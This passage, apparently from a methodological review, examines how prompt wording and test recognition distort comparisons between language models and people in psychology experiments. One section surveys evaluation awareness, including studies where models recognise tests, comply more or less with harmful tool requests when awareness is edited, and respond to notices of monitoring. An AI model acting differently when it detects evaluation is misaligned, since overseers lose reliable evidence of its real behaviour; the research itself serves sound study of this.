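The masked version changes phrases such as "50 points" to "some points" and replaces the instructions with a one-line description of the available responses. The models then did worse than chance, so past choices alone were not enough on average, although they had been for some of the tasks Liu and Ding tested. Oh and Gobet attribute 12.5% of the total loss to the instructions and 75.7% to the content of the stimuli and feedback.

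The 12.5% probably understates the value of the instructions, because the researchers removed them first. A record that reads "You press J and get 0 points" already reveals much of the task, so the models could still infer the rules from it, and information contained in both parts counted towards the record's share. Removing the record first might have given the instructions a larger share. The models had also trained on data from other participants in the same experiments and could have recognised an experiment from its format.

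These results do not apply directly to a chat model that starts a new task with no record of earlier trials. In the network study, the untrained briefing contained only definitions and a pair of drawings, with no such record, and the models scored much higher with it than with the expert briefing. Instructions should matter most when nothing else in the prompt explains what the researcher means by a word like "stress".

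## When a model recognises the test without being told

A model given a blind prompt may still infer the name or aim of a test from the questions, as Watanabe's models did with illusion figures. A small difference between blind and informed answers therefore does not prove that knowing about the test has little effect.

### Personality questions in batches

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having models rate the 100 items of a Big Five personality questionnaire on a five-point scale. The researchers presented the questions in batches of one to 20 and started a new conversation for each batch, so in batches of one, the model never saw two questions together.

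The table shows GPT-4's average scores. The last column expresses the change in standard deviations (SDs) of human scores.

| Trait | One question at a time | 20 at a time | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

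Scores rose on extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and fell on neuroticism, which are the directions people generally consider desirable. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations (SDs), enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. Llama 3's answers changed by 0.98 SDs, and all the other models' answers shifted in the same direction.

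The researchers showed the models five random questions and asked where they came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. This shows that the models could recognise the survey when asked, but not that they did so while answering it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises the same objection to all tests that ask a model whether it is being evaluated.

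A prompt that names the test gives better evidence. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and gave it only one question, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five questions at once. The model still saw only one question, so the label must have caused the shift. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference, which suggests that the effect did not depend on memorised wording.

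O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found a similar pattern in four models from 2024. Each model answered four health questionnaires as a random member of the public, receiving the items either separately or together. In 14 of 16 model-questionnaire combinations, the answers were significantly healthier when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's average score on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 fell from 15.8 to 7.7, but the same model reported more drinking on a questionnaire about alcohol.

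O'Malley points out that recognition is only one possible explanation. A longer prompt may lead the model to write in a more clinical style, or a mixture of items may change the answers in some other way. The models may also tend to choose a middle option when they see an item alone, which on an anxiety scale would look like moderate anxiety. The alcohol scores do not fit this last explanation, because some models' single-item answers were near the bottom of the scale.

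Showing one item at a time also doesn't match how the human baseline was set, since people normally see the whole questionnaire. The population average on the anxiety scale is about 3. The four models averaged 13 to 16 when they saw items separately and 8 to 10 when they saw them all together, so showing all the items made the test easier to recognise and also brought the models' scores closer to the human average.

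### Whether the scores measure personality

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, question what these scores mean. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Some items, such as "I worry about things", indicate neuroticism if the respondent agrees. Reverse items, such as "I keep my cool", indicate it if the respondent disagrees. Let *F* be the average answer to the first kind, *R* the average answer to reverse items and *m* the midpoint of the scale. Then

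trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

response bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

In a made-up example, an anxious person averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reverse ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. This gives a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both has agreed both that it worries and that it stays calm, so its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* should have a low *R*. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two was −0.82 across people and +0.68 across models. If the correlation is *ρ*, response bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the differences, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The ten commercial models, which included Claude and GPT-5.4 models, were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than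 the average person.

This bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. A model that agrees with everything gives consistent answers, so questionnaires with few or no reverse items scored high (0.85 to 0.96) on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency. The consistency disappeared in questionnaires with equal numbers of regular and reverse items.

Meyer and colleagues' results explain differences *between models*, so they do not refute the shift that Salecha and colleagues found *within a model* when it sees more questions. A change that affected all models equally would not appear in Meyer and colleagues' analysis. A general tendency to agree also cannot easily explain why neuroticism fell while the other scores rose.

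GPT-4's scores for single questions were mostly close to the midpoint of 3, so the model may have moved from neutral answers to flattering ones without having a "true" personality to hide. The size of the shift also depended on how the items were worded. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-coded every item, the average shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 SDs. The experiment therefore shows that context changes the answers, but the size of the change does not measure how much a model misrepresents itself.

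### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Personality questions have no correct answers, so it is hard to tell how recognising the test has distorted a model's responses. Each short problem in the Cognitive Reflection Test has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

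*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used 150 new versions of such problems, which assistants wrote without knowing the hypothesis. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. A GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, answered that the rice cooker costs $160, but the correct answer is $80. The model gave the intuitive wrong answer to 86.7% of the problems and the correct answer to 5.3%. GPT-4 answered 98.6% correctly and never gave the intuitive wrong answer.

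GPT-4 may have reasoned better, or it may have learned the solution to a familiar type of problem. Changing only the objects and numbers in a problem cannot show which explanation is right, because the same method still works. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, therefore kept the wording similar but changed the underlying principle. In one original problem, the number of infections in a city doubles every day, so it reaches half its final value one day before the end. In the changed version, the number grows by a constant amount each day, so reaching half the final value takes about half the time.

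OpenAI's o1-preview did well on problems with new numbers but solved only 10% of those with a changed principle. In 82.5% of its errors, it gave the answer to the original problem. In the changed infection problem, the quick answer that the test normally penalises was roughly correct, and familiarity with the test led the model to the wrong answer. Human accuracy changed much less, but only five people took part, and each answered a fifth of the problems.

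More recent models still show some of this pattern. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, with and without written reasoning. Performance was nearly perfect on most classic probability paradoxes but fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised them. Some of the stronger models still named the original problem despite the disguise.

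One disguised problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another. In the original, the contestant wants the car and should switch doors. In the new version, the contestant wants a special sheep, which the host cannot tell from an ordinary one. The host opens a door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one. The host always reveals the ordinary sheep if the contestant has picked the special sheep, does so half the time if the contestant has picked the car, and never does if the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep. The first choice is therefore right with probability 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models gave the classic answer, "switch".

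A model can treat a question as a riddle just because it looks like one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for an inventive solution in more than a third of these cases.

### The same test in late 2026

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave current models a published four-item reflection test and a newly assembled one. The models played people with different personalities, and the prompt stated how reflective each person was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every item correctly, even when playing the least reflective people. GPT-5.6 Sol gave one intuitive wrong answer in 2,400 answers.

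Claude Sonnet 5 gave such answers to 33.3% of the published items, the same rate as the researchers estimated for people who had not seen the items before. The match is misleading because half of the people it played had perfect scores, compared with under 10% of real people. Across the three models that made such errors, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.88 to 0.97, against 0.36 in people. Turning off Sonnet 5's written reasoning removed most of the errors, so they were probably part of playing an unreflective person rather than a failure to reason. The stated reflection level gave the model information about the trait under study, much as an informed prompt does.

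Between 41% and 75% of the human participants had also seen each published item before, compared with 5% to 32% for the new ones. Weatherhead and colleagues adjusted for this statistically to estimate how people would have answered without this experience. Most comparisons of models with people lack such a correction, although familiarity can affect both.

### Evaluation awareness

A model can also recognise that it is taking a test without knowing which one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they detect it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning or analysing its internal activity. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this awareness could bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences.

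In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) directly changed test awareness in three open models. They collected passages in which the models' reasoning mentioned a possible test, identified the associated internal activity, and edited the models to strengthen or weaken it. Before editing, 17.7% of QwQ-32B's answers contained such reasoning. The share fell to 0.8% after weakening and rose to 57.9% after strengthening.

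They then asked the models to use a tool for harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Unedited | Less awareness | More awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Increasing awareness of tests made QwQ and Distill-Qwen much more compliant, but reducing it doubled Qwen3's compliance, so no single correction could remove the effect from all models. The editing did not significantly change how often the models complied with harmful requests for written answers. It may also have altered more than awareness of tests. A model also has less reason to consider the consequences when it compares lines or makes an estimate than when it responds to a harmful request.

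*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports another experiment, in which Knecht and co-workers found less influence. Adding statements about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the answers. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so removing a statement may not remove the recognition behind it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of awareness in the internal activity of all six models it examined, but only some of those signs appeared in the models' output. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness and found that the results were barely related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

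### Telling models that someone is watching

A prompt can also reveal that the model is being observed without giving a hypothesis. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a note that a user who is usually correct had chosen it. Some prompts also included the sentence "Your reasoning is being monitored and logged for research purposes" and an instruction to report reasoning accurately.

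The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of answers without the notice and 21.8% with it, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.38). In a smaller experiment, accuracy was 43.6% without the notice and 44.1% with it. The effect on mentions may vary by model, since Claude Opus 4 mentioned the hint more often with the notice (15% against 7% without it) and some others mentioned it less often. Stronger notices, such as those promising higher ratings for transparency, raised the rate of mentions by at most 6.3 percentage points over the basic notice. With about 220 answers per version, chance could explain that difference.

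Betley and colleagues found a clearer effect in their donation experiment, in which models shifted estimates to help a good cause. Telling the models that the prompt was "part of a model evaluation" and "designed to test your behavior" reduced the bias in almost all the models they tried, although the notice did not mention bias or donations. References to a test were rare in the models' reasoning without this notice, so it probably gave them new information. It may have had more effect than Mehta's notice because it described the model's behaviour as under test, in a task where one answer was more convenient than the other.

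Mehta also told the models to check for hints and report them. This instruction raised the rate of mentions to 100%, but accuracy in the smaller experiment fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models chose the hinted answer more often. Mehta's software also recorded mentions of a hint in 68.2% of answers to questions that contained no hint. Some of these may be counting errors, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted a statement that there was no hint. The drop in accuracy does not depend on this count, but the conditions did not use matched questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the drop.

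## Separating the effect of purpose from other causes in comparisons with people

A prompt that reveals a test's purpose also differs in wording from one that doesn't, and a model may react to either difference. To attribute a change in the answers to the purpose, a researcher has to show that it is larger than the change caused by a rewording that reveals nothing about the purpose. Even then, several other explanations remain, and each needs its own test.

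### Rewordings that reveal nothing

Some apparent effects of wording are random variation. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of social bias, researchers asked a model each question three times in identical words, and the outcome changed in 6.3% of 320 cases. With three equivalent wordings, it changed in 10.5%, so wording accounts for only about 4 of those 10.5 percentage points. Wording had a larger effect on whole scores, and the models' bias scores varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across five wordings.

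Such a comparison works only if the rewording leaves the task unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. By this standard, "Which line looks longer?" and "Which line is actually longer?" do not count as wordings of the same question.

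Larger choices about how to present a task can also change a model's answers, even when they reveal no purpose. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. All 12 task designs used the same definitions, but they differed in whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, answered the two questions together or separately, and gave a confidence score. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Showing six at a time raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models but lowered it in four.

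A change of a few points after a prompt states its purpose is therefore within the range that ordinary design choices produce. The 83-point rise in conformity when Bose named Asch's experiment is far outside that range.

Wording can also change which model looks most biased. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of social bias in Bangla and English, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one Bangla wording and the most biased with another. However, most of the later runs used different software to serve the model. The paper recommends comparing bias scores only when they come from the same prompt.

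Researchers can control for wording by writing several blind and several informed prompts. Suppose four blind wordings produce the expected answer 36%, 39%, 41% and 44% of the time, and four informed ones 81%, 84%, 86% and 89%. The averages, 40% and 85%, differ by 45 points, much more than the 8-point spread within each set. If the informed prompts had averaged 44%, the difference could have been due to wording alone. Some of the blind prompts should include an extra sentence with no relevant information, because the informed prompts are otherwise always longer.

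### Wording in tests of vision

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how faint a pattern can be before a model misses it. They showed eight open vision-language models images of filtered noise and asked whether each contained a pattern, using 25 phrasings. Some replaced "pattern" with a word such as "texture" or "structure", and others changed the word order. Answers about the same images varied with the phrasing, most of all for the InternVL2.5 models. LLaVA-1.5-7B was more stable, but that doesn't necessarily mean it sees well, since a model that always answers "yes" would also be stable.

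Some of these phrasings may ask different questions. A person could reasonably say that random noise has a texture but no pattern.

The scoring can also make a model appear to see better when it has only become more willing to say "yes", because its threshold is the contrast at which it answers "yes" half the time. Suppose that one phrasing leads a model to say "yes" only when it detects a pattern, while another leads it to say "yes" to 20% of the images in which it detects nothing as well. The second phrasing lowers the measured threshold without changing the model's vision, because the model now reaches 50% at the contrast where it detects only 37.5% of the patterns (0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5).

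The curve that the researchers fitted cannot represent this tendency. For contrast *c* and fitted constants *α* and *β*, it is

*P*("yes") = 1 − e^(−(*c*/*α*)^*β*),

which is zero when *c* is zero. A model that says "yes" to blank images doesn't fit this curve. The contrast levels began at zero, so the answers to the blank images could show how much of the variation between phrasings comes from a preference for "yes".

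*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 models on figures that people can see in two ways, such as the duck-rabbit. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to two competing labels, then changed the phrase before the label or replaced the labels with synonyms. The table shows, in per cent, the average probability across models and how often people saw the reading first.

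| Reading | Original prompt | New phrase | Synonymous labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck (or rabbit) | 61 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Young woman (or old) | 51 | 49 | 78 | 100 |
| Cube seen from above (or below) | 62 | 61 | 54 | 11 |

The new phrase hardly changed these averages, though opposite changes in individual models may have cancelled out. Changing the labels had a much larger effect. The probability of a label depends partly on how common its words are, so a synonym can change the result without changing how the model processes the picture. The comparison with people is weak because all the human percentages are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that very few people took part.

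A role can change how a model names what it sees. Most people call a Labrador a "dog", not a "Labrador" or an "animal", while experienced birdwatchers say "robin" where others say "bird". Leong and Lake, in *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies*, found that GPT-4V used more specific names when its system prompt gave it an expert role, but LLaVA did not. As a bird expert, GPT-4V also used more general names for dogs than it did without a role. A novice and an expert may see the same robin equally well, so using different names does not show that they perceive it differently. The blind and informed prompts therefore have to give the model the same role, unlike the prompts in Gui and Toubia's pricing experiment.

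### People's reactions to the same rewordings

People's answers also depend on wording, so sensitivity to wording does not by itself distinguish models from people. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models react to the same changes as people do. They gave 2,578 pairs of survey questions to nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. In some pairs, the second version had a change known to shift people's answers, such as opening with "Wouldn't you agree" or reversing the order of the options. In the others, it had only typos or scrambled letters, which should make little difference to people.

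No model matched the human pattern for all five kinds of bias, and every model reacted significantly to typos or scrambled letters. Llama 2 models trained further on human feedback were generally less sensitive than the original versions to the changes that affect people, and more sensitive to the misspellings. These models are old. The researchers also took the human pattern from earlier studies and did not put the same questions to people, so they had to assume how much the misspellings would have affected human answers.

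Reiter and colleagues had 44,900 human ratings of the same 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of a labelling form. The standard deviation of the estimated shares was 2.7 to 3.3 percentage points across the human forms and 5.6 to 5.7 points across the models' task designs. The forms and the designs did not vary in exactly the same ways, so the roughly twofold difference is only a rough guide.

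These results mean researchers should measure the usual effect of rewording separately for people and for models. If neutral rewordings typically move people's answers by 3 points and a model's by 6, a 6-point change after stating the purpose is twice the usual effect for people but no more than the usual effect for the model.

### Four explanations of an informed-prompt effect

A change larger than any neutral rewording produces can still have several causes, and a different condition helps to expose each.

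| Possible cause | Extra condition | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys an implied instruction | A wrong label | The answers follow the label, not the task |
| The model enacts a script it has learned | Invented content | The published pattern appears in a new story only when the prompt names the experiment |
| The information settles an ambiguous question | An explicit question | The effect disappears once the question has only one reading |
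| The model's preference for an answer shifts | Reversed stimuli | The model keeps giving the same answer after the reversal |

The researcher needs a blind and an informed version of each condition to see whether the *effect of the information* changes between conditions.

A researcher could mislabel Asch's conformity task as "a study of independent judgement". The model should then resist the group if it treats the label as a request, but still conform if it recognises the procedure and acts out the known result.

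Another kind of false information has already proved useful in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), where models reported how many errors they found and some prompts pushed them towards a number that was too high or too low. Compared with the basic prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's average count error shifted up by 1.81 with the high number and down by 1.80 with the low one, so the model followed the content of the hint. GPT-5.4's shifted down by 5.27 with the high number and by 8.55 with the low one, so most of its reaction must have come from something the two prompts shared.

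Explicit instructions often work less well than implied ones, which is not what we would expect if models simply obeyed the implied ones. Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), a trade-press article, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Zaynab Shahid in which the informed prompt named a bias, defined it and told the model to resist it. In three open-weight models, describing a choice as a gain raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without this warning and by 54 with it. Estimates made after a high anchor were 1.9 times as large as those made after a low anchor without the warning, and 1.6 times as large with it, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.15).

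The framing result also differs sharply from Bose's, in which gpt-oss-120B showed an effect of only 2 points until the prompt named the experiment. The two studies used different models, stories and answer formats, so neither result shows the general effect of naming a framing experiment.

Some instructions may be easier for models to carry out than others. In *CogBias* (2026), instructions to avoid bias made answers less dependent on the order of the options, improving that measure by 40.5%, but lowered accuracy on judgement tasks by 4.4%. A model can ignore an option's position directly, but to correct an estimate it also needs to know the size and direction of the error.

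When the content is new, as in Bose's story about logistics, the model can't be remembering particular answers, but it may still be remembering a general pattern. Researchers could go further and invent the experiment itself, with a made-up name. If that name had as large an effect as a real one, knowledge of the real experiment could not be the cause.

Researchers could also invent a result and report it in one version of the prompt, then report the opposite result in another. A model that copies whatever it reads should follow the reported result in each version. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gave models reports of how people had behaved, then tested the models for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models copied the reported bias about equally whether the sample had more than 10,000 people or fewer than 50.

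Researchers can test whether extra information in a prompt only clarifies what they want by asking the model separately how long two lines look and how long they are. If the word "illusion" changes the answers to "Which is longer?" but not to either explicit question, the model probably used the word to work out which of the two was meant. For the earnings calls that Cao and his co-authors used, the explicit question would be about the tone of the transcript alone.

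A model that has developed a bias towards "top" will keep answering "top" after the researcher swaps the arrowheads, and Watanabe's measure *D* can detect this. Swapping them cannot reveal a bias towards "same", because that answer is identical in both versions, so the set also needs pictures with real differences. In questionnaires, reverse-worded items like those Meyer and colleagues analysed serve the same purpose as reversed pictures.

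### A comparison with four conditions

Even a clean measurement of the information's effect on a model leaves open whether people would react in the same way. To find out, researchers have to test people and the model with both prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these percentages give the expected answer:

| | Blind prompt | Informed prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 70 | +10 |
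| Model | 40 | 85 | +45 |

If the model and people both receive the blind prompt, the model scores 20 points lower than people. If both receive the informed prompt, it scores 15 points higher. Many studies in effect compare an informed model with blind people, and here that comparison puts the model 25 points higher. Comparing a blind model with informed people puts it 30 points lower. A researcher with only one pairing could therefore report that the model is much less susceptible than people or much more so, and either statement would be arithmetically correct.

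The table also contains a quantity that none of these gaps measures, the difference between the two reactions to the information:

(85 − 40) − (70 − 60) = 35 points.

The model reacts much more strongly than people do. Two researchers who each tested only one prompt could not discover this, even if each had treated people and the model identically.

Estimating a difference between two changes requires more data than estimating a single score. With 100 people in each group and 160 independent answers from the model to each prompt, the 35-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 19 to 51. The 10-point change in people has a standard error of nearly 7 points and could be due to chance. The researcher would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point change. The real uncertainty is larger because these figures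 leave out variation between items and wordings.

Percentage points can mislead near the ends of the scale, because a model already at 88% has little room to rise. Suppose information raises the rate of expected answers from 50% to 60% in people and from 88% to 96% in a model. People change by 10 points and the model by 8, but the odds of the expected answer rise by half for people and more than triple for the model. In the main example, the model's change is larger in both percentage points and odds, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which measure is used.

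If the informed prompt only names a famous experiment, it gives the model more information than it gives most people. To compare reactions to the purpose more fairly, researchers could explain the hypothesis in plain words to both, or recruit people who already know the experiment. The demand studies found that just stating a hypothesis usually changes people's responses by a few points, so a 10-point change would be large for an ordinary survey task.

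### Identical words or equal understanding

Researchers disagree about which conditions make a comparison fair. Ivanova's default is to give people and models the same instructions, while Gui and Toubia argue that the same wording can result in different tasks for each.

One reason to give models and people identical wording is that it limits the researcher's choices. In the tweet experiment, the estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across 84 combinations of model and task design. With a range that wide, a researcher who is free to adjust the prompt can probably find one that matches the human figure, or one that misses it. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, a comparison of guilt ratings, limits this freedom by first giving GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 instructions matched to those for the human participants. The researchers analysed the prompts meant to reduce bias separately, so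 readers can see the matched result before any attempt to improve it.

Giving people and models the same wording also prevents researchers from assuming too much about people. When Webson and her co-authors gave people the odd prompts that models had received, the people made some of the same sensible guesses as the models.

Cases where identical wording failed support the view that models and people should have an equal understanding of the task. One model performed a 1-back memory task when the instructions asked for 2-back, and models may have taken "stress" in a network drawing in its everyday sense. A low score is then weak evidence about memory or perception. People in a laboratory also have more information than the written text, because they see the equipment and can often ask what an instruction means.

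It is difficult to establish that people and the model understand a test equally well without looking at their results. If a researcher keeps adding explanations until the model scores like people, the match is uninformative. A separate comprehension test avoids this problem. For instance, both people and the model could have to apply the right rule to practice items before the main test, with the pass mark and the permitted explanations fixed in advance.

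Understanding a task is also different from knowing why someone set it. The aim of giving people and models an equal understanding of the task can justify defining stress, which helps either of them judge the drawings, and disclosing that a price is random, which changes the correct answer. It cannot justify mentioning Asch's name, because the name does not help anyone compare lines.

Giving models and people identical words suits research on behaviour, such as whether a model reacts as people do to ordinary text that nobody has adapted for it. Ensuring that both understand the task equally well suits research on abilities and tendencies, such as whether a model can compare two lengths, or whether an irrelevant number sways its estimate when it knows what to estimate. For a company that only wants to forecast what customers will do, the best prompt is the one that best predicts new human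 data, whether or not it meets either standard. In the latest version of their paper on moral scenarios, Schröder and colleagues accordingly advise researchers to check the similarity between models and people for each experiment.

When both standards are relevant, researchers can run the comparison under each. The difference between the results shows how much of the gap between the model and people depends on the extra explanation.

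### What a report of the comparison must state

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know what each side received. A report should therefore state:

- the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any earlier conversation, and everything that people read or heard, including the recruitment notice and practice items
- whether people could guess the purpose, according to questions after the test, and whether the model could identify the test in a separate conversation
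- whether the human scores come from the same study or an earlier one, and who the participants were
- which human and model conditions the main result compares, and which of the four the researchers did not test
- which answer counts as correct or human-like, and under which reading of the question
- the model's version and settings, and the number of refusals and unreadable answers for each prompt

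Studies should report the numbers of items, wordings and repeats separately, because a large total can come from only a few items. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* used 12,350 model calls but only five items for each bias. Even if the results for all five items shift in the same direction, the lowest *p*-value a two-sided sign test across items can give is 0.0625, and repeating the same items more times would not lower it.

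The stated uncertainty should also cover these choices. For offensive language, Reiter and colleagues calculated a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points from the number of tweets alone, and 11.1 points after including variation between runs and task designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* adds that averaging over more items, wordings and repeats reduces random error. Averaging does not remove the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the scoring method, so researchers should show how the result changes under the alternatives.
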